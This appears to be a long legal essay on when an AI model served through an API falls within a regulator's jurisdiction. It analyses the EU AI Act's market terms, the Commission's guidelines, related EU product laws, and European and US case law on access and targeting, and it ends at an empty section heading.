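# When a model served through an API falls within a regulator's jurisdiction

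## The question and the legal terms it turns on

An artificial intelligence (AI) model consists of a large file of numbers and the code that runs it. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download. Others keep it on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A developer can train such a model in one country, run it in a second and answer requests from a third. Regulators in any of these countries, or in any country where people rely on the answers, may want to apply their own rules on safety, transparency or discrimination.

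Jurisdiction determines whether those rules apply, and it is harder to settle for a hosted model than for a physical product such as a boiler. When a boiler is sold across a border, the law of the market where it is sold applies to it. With a hosted model, only a request and an answer cross the border. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, still takes its market terms from product law, and much of the disagreement about its reach comes from applying those terms to a service.

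### What happens when software calls a hosted model

The customer's program sends a message to an internet address run by the developer or a cloud company working for it. The message contains an account key for billing, the name of the model and the input, which might be a question, a document or an image. A server runs the model on the input and sends back the answer. The model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, stay on the server, so the customer never holds a copy of the model.

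Suppose a developer with its seat in Canada hosts a general-purpose model on servers in the United States. A company in Singapore calls the model through the API and builds a hiring tool on it that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The company sells the tool to an employer in France, whose recruiters log in through a web browser and use the ranking to decide whom to interview.

When a recruiter in Lyon uploads forty CVs, they go first to the Singapore company's software and then to the American servers, and the ranking comes back by the same route. The Canadian developer contracts with and invoices the Singapore company, and the traffic it sees probably comes from that company's own machines. Apart from any clues in a CV written in French, the requests may contain no sign that an employer in France will receive the ranking.

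Five places could tie this exchange to a country: the developer's seat (Canada), the server (the United States), the paying customer (Singapore), the end user (the recruiter in France) and the place where someone uses the answer (also France, where the employer makes its hiring decision). The last two can be in different countries. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) describes a similar case, in which an EU company hands its recruitment to an operator outside the EU that runs the AI system, so only the result reaches the EU. In the French case the employer operates the tool itself, so both the tool and its results are used in the EU.

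A developer moves its seat rarely and deliberately. The server's location is much less stable, since a cloud operator can shift work between data centres because of load or cost, and the customer may never learn in which country the computing happened. The developer may be unable to tell where the model is used. The Aspen Institute's *International Law and Order in Cyberspace*, an essay on cloud computing, concludes from such facts that the cloud transcends geography and that jurisdiction can no longer rest on territorial thinking. That goes a little far for a hosted model, because every step in the exchange happens somewhere. The difficulty is that the steps happen in several countries, each with a plausible claim to jurisdiction.

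### Making rules, hearing cases and enforcing

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes the distinction from the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make law for particular people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its power to apply law to someone, mainly through courts and administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel compliance. The Restatement separates them because different rules govern each.

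The EU might validly make a rule that covers the Canadian developer, and an EU authority or court might validly find that the developer broke it. But if the developer has no office, staff or money in the EU, the EU could have difficulty collecting a fine, because its officials cannot ordinarily act in Canada without Canada's consent. A rule can therefore apply to a developer even when nobody can enforce it against them.

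According to the Restatement, customary international law requires a genuine connection between a state and what it makes rules about. The connection is usually territory or nationality, and sometimes the state's security or a concern that all states share. The Restatement extracts in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an open online casebook, say that a state may make law for conduct within its territory and for conduct that has a substantial effect there. In the hiring case, the United States could point to computing on its soil, and France could point to the effect on applicants for French jobs.

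Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is strong enough to justify jurisdiction. His example is a payment in US dollars that clears through a correspondent account at a US bank, and he has argued elsewhere, with a co-author, that this is too weak a basis for US jurisdiction. A similar doubt applies when a server is in a country only because a cloud company had spare capacity there.

Several states can have a genuine connection at once, and international law offers only weak means of choosing among them. Under the 1987 Restatement, customary law barred a state from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 version treats reasonableness only as a principle for interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that state practice is too sparse to support a customary rule, but he would still derive a duty of restraint from general principles such as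 proportionality and non-intervention. Being regulated at home also gives a company little protection from foreign law. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers that British law already regulated.

In practice, jurisdiction depends mostly on the wording of each statute. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within US territory unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act expressly extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU.

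### The AI Act's vocabulary

Article 2 depends on terms that Article 3 defines. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists sixty-eight definitions, of which seven or eight matter for a hosted model.

Under the Act, an *AI system* is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The hiring tool fits this definition because its ranking of candidates is a recommendation.

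A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, a gap that Hermanns and colleagues criticise. They give GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which adds an interface that makes the model usable. The Act imposes no direct duties for models that are not general-purpose, and regulates them only through the systems that contain them.

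A *provider* is a person or body that has developed a system or a general-purpose model, or had someone else develop it, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Putting a system into service under that name is also enough, and it makes no difference whether the provider charges for it. Development alone does not make anyone a provider. In the hiring case, the Canadian developer may be the provider of the model, and the Singapore company may be the provider of the tool. The Singapore company would then also be a *downstream provider*, the Act's term for the provider of a system that integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's.

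A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity. The French employer is clearly a deployer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) points out that the roles of deployer, importer and distributor exist for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Calling a model through an API does not in itself make the Singapore company a deployer of that model. The company would be a deployer of its own tool if it used the tool to hire its own staff.

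The three market terms cause the difficulty. *Making available on the market* means supplying a system or general-purpose model, paid or free, in the course of a commercial activity, for distribution or use on the Union market. *Placing on the market* means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use in the Union.

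Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that the Act defines neither "supply" nor "in the course of a commercial activity". For commercial activity he turns to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, which equates it with providing goods in a business-related context. Whether remote access to a model amounts to supply is contested. Recent drafting still uses the vocabulary of goods. Recital 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes a transitional period depend on whether "at least one individual unit" of a high-risk system reached the market before a cut-off date. A unit is much harder to identify for a tool that recruiters open in a browser than for a physical product such as a boiler.

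### Who falls under the Act

Article 2(1) lists the people to whom the Act applies. Three of its points decide most cases involving a hosted model.

| Point | Who | What it covers | Link to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers, wherever they have their seat | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | Placing a system or model on the market in the EU, or putting a system into service there |
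| (b) | Deployers | AI systems | The deployer's establishment or location in the EU |
| (c) | Providers and deployers in third countries | AI systems | Use of the system's output in the EU |

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change any of the three. It replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2, which concern regulated products and data protection, and added a paragraph 13 on overlaps with product legislation. In Article 3, it narrowed the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions of company size. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* page compares the old and new wording and shows no change to points (a) to (c).

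Points (b) and (c) cover systems, not models. Pistillo adds that even within point (a), "putting into service" applies only to systems. A general-purpose model on its own therefore falls under the Act only if its provider places it on the EU market. On this wording, the use of a ranking in France brings whoever provides or deploys the hiring tool under the Act, but does not by itself bring in the developer of the underlying model.

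Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and then makes that system available on the market or puts it into service also counts as having placed the model on the market. In the example, a separate company built the hiring tool. If the Canadian developer had built it and sold it in France, the developer would also have counted as placing its model on the market.

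The rest of Article 2(1) adds importers and distributors of systems, manufacturers that sell a system together with their own product, the EU representatives of foreign providers, and affected persons in the EU. Later paragraphs exclude, among other things, military and national security uses, systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, testing before market release, and many open-source systems. Paragraphs 7 and 9 leave data-protection and consumer law in force alongside the Act. A French data-protection authority with questions about the forty CVs would have to establish jurisdiction under its own statute, whatever the answer under Article 2.

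A company can also fall within Article 2 before a particular duty applies to it. According to the European Commission's timeline, the definitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the obligations for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Recruitment tools are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for systems on that list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some recent guidance still gives August 2026 as the starting date, including *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), published in October.

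Their study is more useful on the gap between legal scope and commercial pressure. A French employer that expects to be held responsible for a hiring tool will ask its supplier for test results, documentation and audit rights, and the supplier will ask the model's developer for the same. The developer in Canada may do much of what the Act requires because a customer insists on it. Okoro and Radeljić are right to treat this as contractual exposure, since a contract clause does not put the developer under the regulator's authority, and a breach of it is a matter between the parties.

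### Four tests

The AI Act is one legislature's attempt to tie a remote service to a territory. Most positions in the statutes, guidance and commentary on hosted services rest on one or more of four tests.

- Under the access test, a model is within a territory's rules once its supplier gives people there access to it.
- Under the targeting test, the rules apply only if the supplier aims its service at the territory.
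- Under the output test, the rules apply where someone uses the system's output.
- Under the location test, the place of the developer, the servers or the model's parameters decides.

A single statute can use more than one jurisdictional test. In Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act, point (c) covers systems based on where their output is used, and point (b) covers deployers based on where they are located. Point (a) is harder to classify because it depends on the phrase "on the Union market", which could mean that customers in the EU can buy from the supplier or that the supplier set out to sell to them.

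## The view that giving access is enough

The European Commission comes closest to the view that giving access is enough. In its reading, a developer that opens an API to customers in the EU places the model on the EU market, even if the parameters stay on a server on another continent. The Commission bases this reading on binding articles but sets it out in guidelines that bind nobody outside the Commission.

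### From Article 2 to the Commission's guidelines

In a simpler case than the hiring tool, a French software company opens an account directly with the Canadian developer, pays by card and sends requests to the general-purpose model on the American servers. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers the developer if it has placed the model on the EU market, even though it is based in Canada. The wording does not mention where the servers are.

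Together, Articles 3(9) and 3(10) require a first supply, as part of a business activity, "for distribution or use on the Union market". The French company uses the model and the developer charges for it, though a free trial would also count. Only the meanings of "supply" and "on the Union market" remain open to argument.

On supply, the Commission relies on recital 97, which lists ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market: software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies. Since the list includes APIs as well as downloads, the legislature evidently did not think that a customer has to receive the parameters. The articles also give some support. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by what it can do "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which presupposes more than one way.

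The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, expand the recital into nine examples. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there through

- a software library or package,
- an API,
- a public repository from which people can download it,
- a physical copy,
- a cloud computing service,
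- a copy installed on the customer's own infrastructure,
- a chatbot that people reach through a web page, or
- a mobile app in an app store.

The ninth example is a model that a company uses only internally, for processes essential to a product or service offered to others or for processes that affect people's rights in the Union. In the API, chatbot and app examples, the parameters normally stay with the developer.

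Another paragraph of the guidelines fits the French company almost exactly. When a developer first makes its model available to a downstream company on the Union market, the Commission regards the developer as the model's provider, while the downstream company may become the provider of any system it builds. Sales through an intermediary are less clear, because the guidelines say that a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to someone else's repository, but give no matching example for a cloud company that offers other firms' models in its own catalogue. By the same logic, the developer would be the provider there too if the model carries its name.

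If giving access is enough, opening the API counts as placing the model on the market, and a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before doing so. It must also keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Act exempts some open-source developers from some of these duties, but only if they publish the model's parameters, so a developer that offers only API access does not qualify.

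These duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's rough criterion is more than 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute and an ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model trained with ten times that amount solely to transcribe speech would not qualify, because it performs a narrow task, so opening an API for it in France would not make its developer the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

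The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it has announced that it will base enforcement on its own reading. According to the Commission's questions-and-answers page, enforcement has included fines since 2 August 2026. A developer can argue that API access is not supply, but it may have to wait for an adverse decision before it can take that argument to court.

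The guidelines give much less guidance on what "on the Union market" means. Eight of the nine examples repeat the phrase without explaining it. The questions-and-answers page describes placing on the market as "first availability", which is looser than the Act's "supply", but it doesn't address a sign-up page written for Canadian customers that happens to accept French ones. The access test fills this gap by treating a model as available in France if a person there can open an account and the developer then serves them. This is easy to apply, and it is not unfair to developers, who decide which countries their sign-up forms and payment systems accept. But it is an inference, and the Commission also wants its examples read in line with the Blue Guide, whose test for online sales is whether the offer is aimed at customers in the EU.

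### The objection that nothing changes hands

The main objection to treating API access as supply also comes from the Blue Guide. It says that making a product available supposes an offer or agreement, after manufacture, to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product, such as by sale, loan, hire, leasing or gift. An API customer receives neither ownership nor possession. The developer keeps the file, can change it at any time and can close the account, while the customer receives only answers. On this view the developer sells a service performed with a model, much as a laboratory sells blood-test results without putting its analyser on the market.

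The Commission cannot easily dismiss this, because it tied its own examples to the Blue Guide. Its defenders have several replies, some better than others.

One argument for this view is that Article 3(10) covers supply for use as well as for distribution, and an API customer clearly uses the model. This supports the view only a little, because "for use" describes the purpose of the supply, and there must still be a supply. Someone who hires a cement mixer to use it, for example, still receives the mixer.

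A better reply relies on the Blue Guide's wording, which covers ownership, possession and other rights concerning the product. An API contract does give the customer a right to use the model. But the guide's passage on *placing* a product on the market refers more narrowly to other *property* rights, and a revocable permission to send requests is hard to describe as property. Read literally, the two passages would let a developer make a model available without ever placing it on the market, even though placing it just means making it available there for the first time. More likely, the drafters did not have remote access in mind, and if so, the word "property" is weak evidence about whether access is enough.

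Defenders can also point out that a transfer under the Blue Guide does not require physical handover, so a manufacturer can place a boiler on the market while it is still in the warehouse. But the buyer expects to collect the boiler eventually, whereas an API customer never receives the model.

That leaves recital 97, and here I think the argument is won, or nearly so.

 

In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify reading a provision clearly against its wording. Following Recital 97 does not conflict with that rule, because the Act leaves "supply" undefined and the word is wide enough to cover supplying access, as it covers supplying electricity. Where an article's wording allows more than one reading and a recital covers the exact case in dispute, a court has good reason to follow the recital. Parliament and the Council adopted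 Recital 97 for general-purpose models in particular, whereas the Blue Guide is the Commission's own general commentary on products. Excluding access from "supply" would also greatly narrow the reach of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, since many developers of the most capable models sell access and keep the parameters.

### Remote software in other product laws

Three other EU laws deal with software that stays on someone else's server, and their drafters did not settle on one technique.

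Article 6 of the Medical Devices Regulation (2017), on distance sales, first requires any device offered online to a person established in the Union to comply with the Regulation. Its second paragraph covers a device that is "not placed on the market" but that a business uses to provide a diagnostic or therapeutic service, at a distance, to a person in the Union. A company in Boston that runs a Lyon clinic's scans through its own image-analysis software and sends back a diagnosis falls under the second paragraph.

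Critics of the Commission can draw on Article 6, where the legislature treated remote use as something other than placing on the market and wrote a separate rule to cover it. The AI Act has no such rule for models, so perhaps remote use of a model falls outside the Act. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Boston company operates the software itself and sells a diagnosis. An API customer chooses the inputs, decides what to do with the outputs and often builds its own product on the model, which is closer to using a tool than to buying a result.

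The new Product Liability Directive supports the Commission's view. It makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for damage from defective products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, and a recital explains that this holds whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer as a service. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after placing it on the market, defectiveness is assessed with regard to the moment when that control ends. Under the Directive, a product can therefore be on the market while its maker still controls it, as is normal for a hosted model.

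The Cyber Resilience Act (2024), whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, covers remote software only as part of a product with digital elements. The Act calls this "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. If the Canadian developer sells a phone app that sends every question to its servers, the Act covers both the app and the processing on those servers. It generally does not cover stand-alone online services, and the NIS 2 Directive sets separate cybersecurity rules for cloud services.

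EU product law has no general principle on whether giving remote access to software places it on the market. The answer varies with the statute, which is a reason to give the AI Act's own recital more weight than analogies from related laws. Likewise, the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not extend to other Union laws, including those on liability. A court hearing a claim over a defective hosted model would have to decide for itself when the model reached the market.

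### Once, or unit by unit

For ordinary goods, the Blue Guide applies the market terms to each individual product, not to the type. If a manufacturer launched a boiler design in 2020 and new safety rules took effect in 2025, a boiler of that design that first reaches the market in 2026 must meet the new rules, even though identical boilers were already in use.

It is not obvious what counts as a unit of a hosted model. There is one set of parameters, perhaps copied across many servers, but thousands of accounts and millions of requests. If each new account counted as a unit, the developer would be placing its model on the market again every day, whereas it does so only once if the model itself is the unit.

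The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is placed on the market only once. They treat it as a single model from the start of its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of that model's lifecycle and does not create a new model. The guidelines' examples of placing on the market likewise refer to the first time a model becomes available. The argument for counting each unit as a separate placement rests mainly on the Blue Guide, which the guidelines also tell readers to follow.

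The difference matters because, under a transitional rule, providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of later models must comply from the start. Suppose the Canadian developer first opened its API to EU customers in May 2025.

| What the developer does | If it places the model once | If each new account is a placement |
|---|---|---|
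| Signs up a new French customer in October 2026 | Has until 2 August 2027 | Must already comply |
| Offers new customers a version in 2026 that it trained further from the same pre-training run | Has until 2 August 2027 | Must already comply |
| Releases a model from a new pre-training run in 2026 | Must comply on release | Must comply on release |

Counting by account would make the transitional period nearly useless for any hosted model that still accepts customers, which is very unlikely to have been the purpose. But counting once also has an awkward result, shown in the middle row. Read literally, the guidelines allow a developer to keep improving a model from early 2025 through further training, until it is far more capable than the version that first reached the market, and still claim the later deadline.

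For high-risk systems, recital 39 of the 2026 amendment to the AI Act sets the condition that "at least one individual unit" reached the market in time. This condition would be odd to include if one placement already covered every later unit, which suggests that the drafters started from the Blue Guide's rule and wanted to soften it. The recital does not cover general-purpose models, for which the idea of a single placement rests on the Commission's guidelines and the word "first" in Article 3(9).

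Under either approach, the relevant date is when the model reached the *Union* market. A developer that launched in North America in early 2025 and admitted European customers that September gets no transitional period. The same uncertainty will come up in liability cases, because the old product liability rules still govern products that reached the market before the new Directive's cut-off date.

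### Hosted systems and "putting into service"

The objection that nothing changes hands matters more for models than for systems, because the Act has a second trigger for systems. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for the supplier's own use, is enough.

In the hiring case, the Singapore company gives the French employer's recruiters logins, and the employer starts ranking candidates with the tool. The employer is the deployer, ranking candidates is the intended purpose, and the company dealt with the employer directly. If the company sells the same tool on standard terms to any employer in the EU, it has probably also placed the tool on the market. If it built the tool only for this employer, "putting into service" is the more natural description. Article 2(1)(a) applies in both cases.

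A supplier of hosted software could repeat the Blue Guide argument here and deny that a login is a supply, but the argument is weaker for putting into service. In product law, that term has traditionally meant first use by the end user in the Union, and it covers products that are never sold, such as a machine that a factory builds for itself. The AI Act's definition includes own use, where there is no recipient and nothing to transfer. If supply for own use needs no transfer, supply to a recruiter in Lyon who logs in to a server in Virginia should not need one either.

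The place of use is usually where the deployer works with the system, though this can be harder to settle when a company has several offices. If a French group buys the tool and only its Montreal branch logs in, the supplier can argue that it put nothing into service in the Union. "First use" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the first use of the tool by anyone in the EU or the first use by each new employer. This again raises the question of whether the rule applies once or per unit.

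A developer that offers only a model faces no second trigger. The Commission narrows this gap by treating a model as placed on the Union market once someone puts a system containing it into service there, even if the developer first supplied the model abroad. This does not apply if the developer has clearly excluded the EU.

### The European Product Act

The EU is revising the New Legislative Framework, a set of 2008 measures that supplies standard definitions and procedures for EU product laws and from which the AI Act took its market terms. In *European product act*, a 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, Ashton describes this as one of three reviews under that name, alongside those of the Standardisation Regulation and the Market Surveillance Regulation. The Commission planned to propose all three in the third quarter of 2026. According to a Council of the European Union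 (2026) note, the revision should produce two acts, one of which, the European Product Act, would combine the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance.

Only the other act, a new standardisation regulation, has a confirmed proposal. The law firm MAAK Law records that the Commission proposed it on 6 October 2026, and that an evaluation three days later still described the combined act as part of the planned package. The standardisation proposal concerns how European bodies write technical standards and does not address the meaning of "placing on the market". *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four.

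Little in the preparations for the main act suggests that it will define remote access. Ashton notes that the Commission's 2022 evaluation criticised the present framework for concentrating on the moment a product first reaches the market, but the criticism concerned recycled and repaired goods, whose safety may need checking again later. The consultation that followed covered digital product passports, the circular economy and the bodies that assess conformity. The pressure on market surveillance comes from low-value parcels, of which an estimated 5.8 billion entered the EU in 2025, up from 4.6 billion in 2024. The draft described in Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) would make online marketplaces liable for goods, charge a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement.

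AI has been a minor topic. *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products*, which the advisory European Economic and Social Committee adopted in April 2026, recommends that future revisions of the market surveillance rules address the specific characteristics of AI and other digital technologies. Even if the Commission took up that advice, new general definitions would not automatically replace the AI Act's own definitions in Article 3. They would influence the Act indirectly, probably through a rewritten Blue Guide, where a sentence on hosted software could support the access test more than the rest of the package would.

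## The view that only services aimed at the territory count

Under the targeting test, a hosted model falls within a territory's rules only if its supplier aims the service at people there. The argument for the test is that a web page a company puts up in Toronto also loads in Lyon and Lagos, whether or not the company wants readers there. If access alone were enough, every online business would have to follow the law of every connected country.

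Few people argue that a regulator has jurisdiction merely because a service is accessible in its territory. Even the access test requires the developer to serve a customer there. The access and targeting tests therefore give different results only for suppliers that serve customers in a country without having sought them. Most of the case law concerns holidays, perfume and clothing, so it needs some adapting to apply to an API.

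### The European precedents

The leading judgment, the European Court of Justice's *Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter GmbH & Co KG* (2010), joined two travel disputes. Peter Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a freighter voyage with a German company after reading about it on a German intermediary's website. He decided that the ship did not match the description, refused to board, and sued in Austria for the roughly €5,000 the company had not refunded. In the other case, Oliver Heller, who lived in Germany, reserved rooms by email at the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria and left without paying. The hotel sued him in Austria, and Heller objected that only German courts could hear the claim.

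Under the EU regulation then in force, consumers could insist on their home courts if the business "directs" its activities to their country. The court held that a website does not meet this condition merely because people in the country can open it. The business must have shown, before any contract, that it intended to deal with consumers there. A company that posts catalogues abroad spends money to reach a particular country, which shows its intention. A website reaches every country at no extra cost, so its availability in one of them does not show such an intention.

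The court left it to national judges to look for signs of that intention. It treated two as clear expressions of it: naming the country among those served, and paying a search engine to bring the site to consumers there. Weaker signs may need to be combined. They include

- the international nature of the business,
- a telephone number with an international code,
- a domain name other than that of the trader's own country,
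- travel directions from other countries,
- mention of customers in other countries, and
- a language or currency not generally used where the trader is based.

An email or postal address does not count as evidence of targeting, because local customers need it too. Letting customers conclude the contract on the site is not decisive either, so an open API sign-up form proves little by itself. However, a business does not have to direct its activity abroad "in a substantial way", a requirement the European Parliament rejected.

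*Pammer* decided which court hears a consumer dispute. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the same court used targeting to decide whether EU trade mark law applied at all, which is closer to a regulator's question. Sellers on eBay's British site had offered L'Oréal goods meant for markets outside Europe, some of them still in Hong Kong. The court rejected eBay's argument that EU law could not apply to goods that might never reach the EU. It held that the law applies once the offer targets consumers in the territory, even if the seller, the server and the goods are all elsewhere. A site merely being accessible from the territory is not enough, the court added, since EU law would then wrongly cover sites plainly meant for other countries. It gave particular weight to any statement of where the seller is willing to deliver.

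Article 3(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 contains a targeting rule. It covers a company with no EU establishment that processes data about people in the Union in connection with offering them goods or services, paid or free, or monitoring their behaviour there. European authorities pursued Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, on the monitoring ground. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted guidelines in 2019 that reuse the *Pammer* signs and work through examples. In one, a university in Zurich opens a master's programme to anyone with enough German and English, does not advertise to EU students and takes fees only in Swiss francs. The board finds no intention to target the Union. The GDPR does apply when the same university advertises at German and Austrian universities for its summer courses.

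The Zurich example is the best European authority for a developer that sells to anyone. The board's guidelines are less helpful to a developer working behind another company's product. Under them, a data processor, a company that handles data on another's behalf, is covered when its work relates to the other company's targeting. For example, an American cloud host can fall under the GDPR because its American client aims a health app at people in the EU.

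The Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online platforms and other intermediaries, has a broader test. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), a provider needs a "substantial connection" to the Union. An establishment there is enough, and so is targeting, for which the recitals add newer signs such as an app in a national app store or customer service in a local language. A provider also qualifies if it has many users in one or more member states relative to their population, even if it never targeted them. The UK's Online Safety Act contains a similar test based on user numbers. This kind of test is harder to apply to an API, since the developer can count its business accounts but often not the people who use the model through them.

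### The American parallel

American courts face a related question when someone sues a defendant from another state or country, because constitutional due process requires the defendant to have enough contact with the state where the court sits. This requirement limits a court's power to hear a case and does not determine which regulator's rules apply, but the arguments about online services are much the same.

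In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let a California actress sue the Florida-based writer and editor of a *National Enquirer* article in California, because they had aimed the article at that state and knew it would harm her there. In *Zippo* (1997), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania made jurisdiction depend on how interactive and commercial a website was. It found jurisdiction over a Californian news service that had about 3,000 paying subscribers in Pennsylvania. This test is less useful now that almost every commercial site is interactive.

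In *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied *Calder* to a Canadian software company. Briskin bought sportswear from a retailer's website on his phone in California. He alleged that Shopify, which ran the checkout unseen, had placed tracking cookies on the phone, built a profile of him and sold it. Shopify replied that it treated all states alike and that only 8% of its merchants were in California. An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling supported Shopify by requiring a defendant to have focused on the state in particular.

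The court overruled that requirement. It reasoned that a company could otherwise direct its business at all fifty states and escape suit in each of them. It is now enough that the company chose its contacts with the state and that they are not "random, isolated, or fortuitous". Special treatment of a state still counts as evidence. In an earlier case, the court relied partly on a Hong Kong video site's arrangements to make its pages load faster in the United States. In *Briskin*, knowledge was a major factor, because Shopify conceded that its technology could show that the phone was in California.

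A later ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026), concerns a company much more like a small API developer. Customers sued an Estonian firm that sells software for cryptocurrency trading over a data breach, and two of three judges allowed the case to proceed in California. The firm could see users' IP addresses and charged value added tax according to their location. Its privacy policy had a section on California rights, and its contract with the network company Cloudflare chose California law. Judge Miller dissented, noting that the customers had not alleged that they gave the firm a billing address, or even that they had connected from a California address and not through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. He thought the privacy policy was weak evidence, since most online companies have a similar section on California, just as they do on the GDPR. The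 decision is not binding precedent.

Elsewhere the law is less favourable to plaintiffs. Freshfields' *If You're Everywhere, Can You Be Sued Anywhere?* (2026) contrasts *Briskin* with *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), in which the Third Circuit refused to let a customer sue the pizza chain Papa Johns in Pennsylvania over code that recorded visits to its website. The court said the customer needed at least to allege that the company knew he was in Pennsylvania before it sent the code to his browser. The Supreme Court has left open since 2014 how "virtual contacts" affect jurisdiction. The law firm Dechert reports that trial courts have cited *Briskin* both for and against jurisdiction.

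The law professor Eric Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, notes that Briskin's claims failed in January 2026, when the trial judge found no factual support for them. He also asks whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere, which is the central question for a model sold worldwide. The regulation in *Pammer* nearly answers it, because it covers a business that directs its activities to "several States including" the consumer's. A business that sets out to sell in every country has therefore aimed at France, though a court would still want evidence of that intent.

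### The signs on an API sign-up page

Suppose the Canadian developer sells API access through a web page in English, with prices in US dollars. The traditional signs are of little help in determining which territories that page is aimed at.

English is the developer's own language, so using it does not count as a sign of targeting under *Pammer*. *The Blue Guide*, a set of European Commission slides on product rules by Orsolya Deli-Vidács, lists the use of EU languages as a sign of targeting, but English is an official EU language, so every page in English would meet that criterion. A French version proves little because French is an official language of Canada, but a Polish version would be informative.

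US dollars are a foreign currency in Canada, so charging in them there is literally a sign under *Pammer*, but a weak one because software companies everywhere charge in dollars. Euro prices would point towards the EU. The domain name can be weak evidence too. Many AI companies use ".ai", which belongs to the Caribbean territory of Anguilla, without aiming their services there.

A list of supported countries is the best evidence on the page. Some large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have published lists of countries where they offer API access. A list that includes France names a country served, as in *Pammer*, and marks out a delivery area, as in *L'Oréal*. Even if France is one of 150 entries and received no special attention, the developer chose the entries and could have left it out. The university in the Zurich example had published nothing comparable. A drop-down menu that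 came with the payment software and includes every country is much weaker evidence, since the developer may never have looked at it.

A developer learns from a billing address in Lyon where the customer is, but only once the customer signs up, and under *Pammer* the relevant evidence is from before the contract. The first French address therefore shows little about whether the developer was aiming its service at France. But a developer that keeps accepting French customers after two hundred such addresses can hardly claim that it does not envisage having any.

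A foreign company that sells digital services to private customers in the EU generally owes value added tax (VAT) in the customer's country. Business customers usually account for the tax themselves and give the seller their VAT number. A field for EU VAT numbers is therefore good evidence that the developer expects European business customers. This is true even if tax law forces the developer to collect the numbers, because EU VAT questions arise only for a company that sells into the EU. The court in *Pammer* discounted contact details that the law requires, but a trader must publish those even if it sells only at home.

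Local sales staff, such as a team in Paris, are close to conclusive evidence that a service is aimed at the territory. Under the Digital Services Act, an establishment in the EU is enough on its own. A lack of local staff is much weaker evidence that the service is not aimed there, because developers can sell an API entirely through a web page.

If a developer advertises an option to keep data on servers in the EU, that is strong evidence that it is aiming the service at the EU, because the customers most likely to want the option are those under European data rules. A server in Frankfurt is no evidence of the developer's intentions if the cloud company picked it for its spare capacity.

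For a developer tool sold worldwide, the account and payment arrangements are the useful evidence, and the page's wording and appearance matter little. Courts developed those older signs for hotels and shops, which adapt their websites to the customers they want.

### Customers who come unprompted

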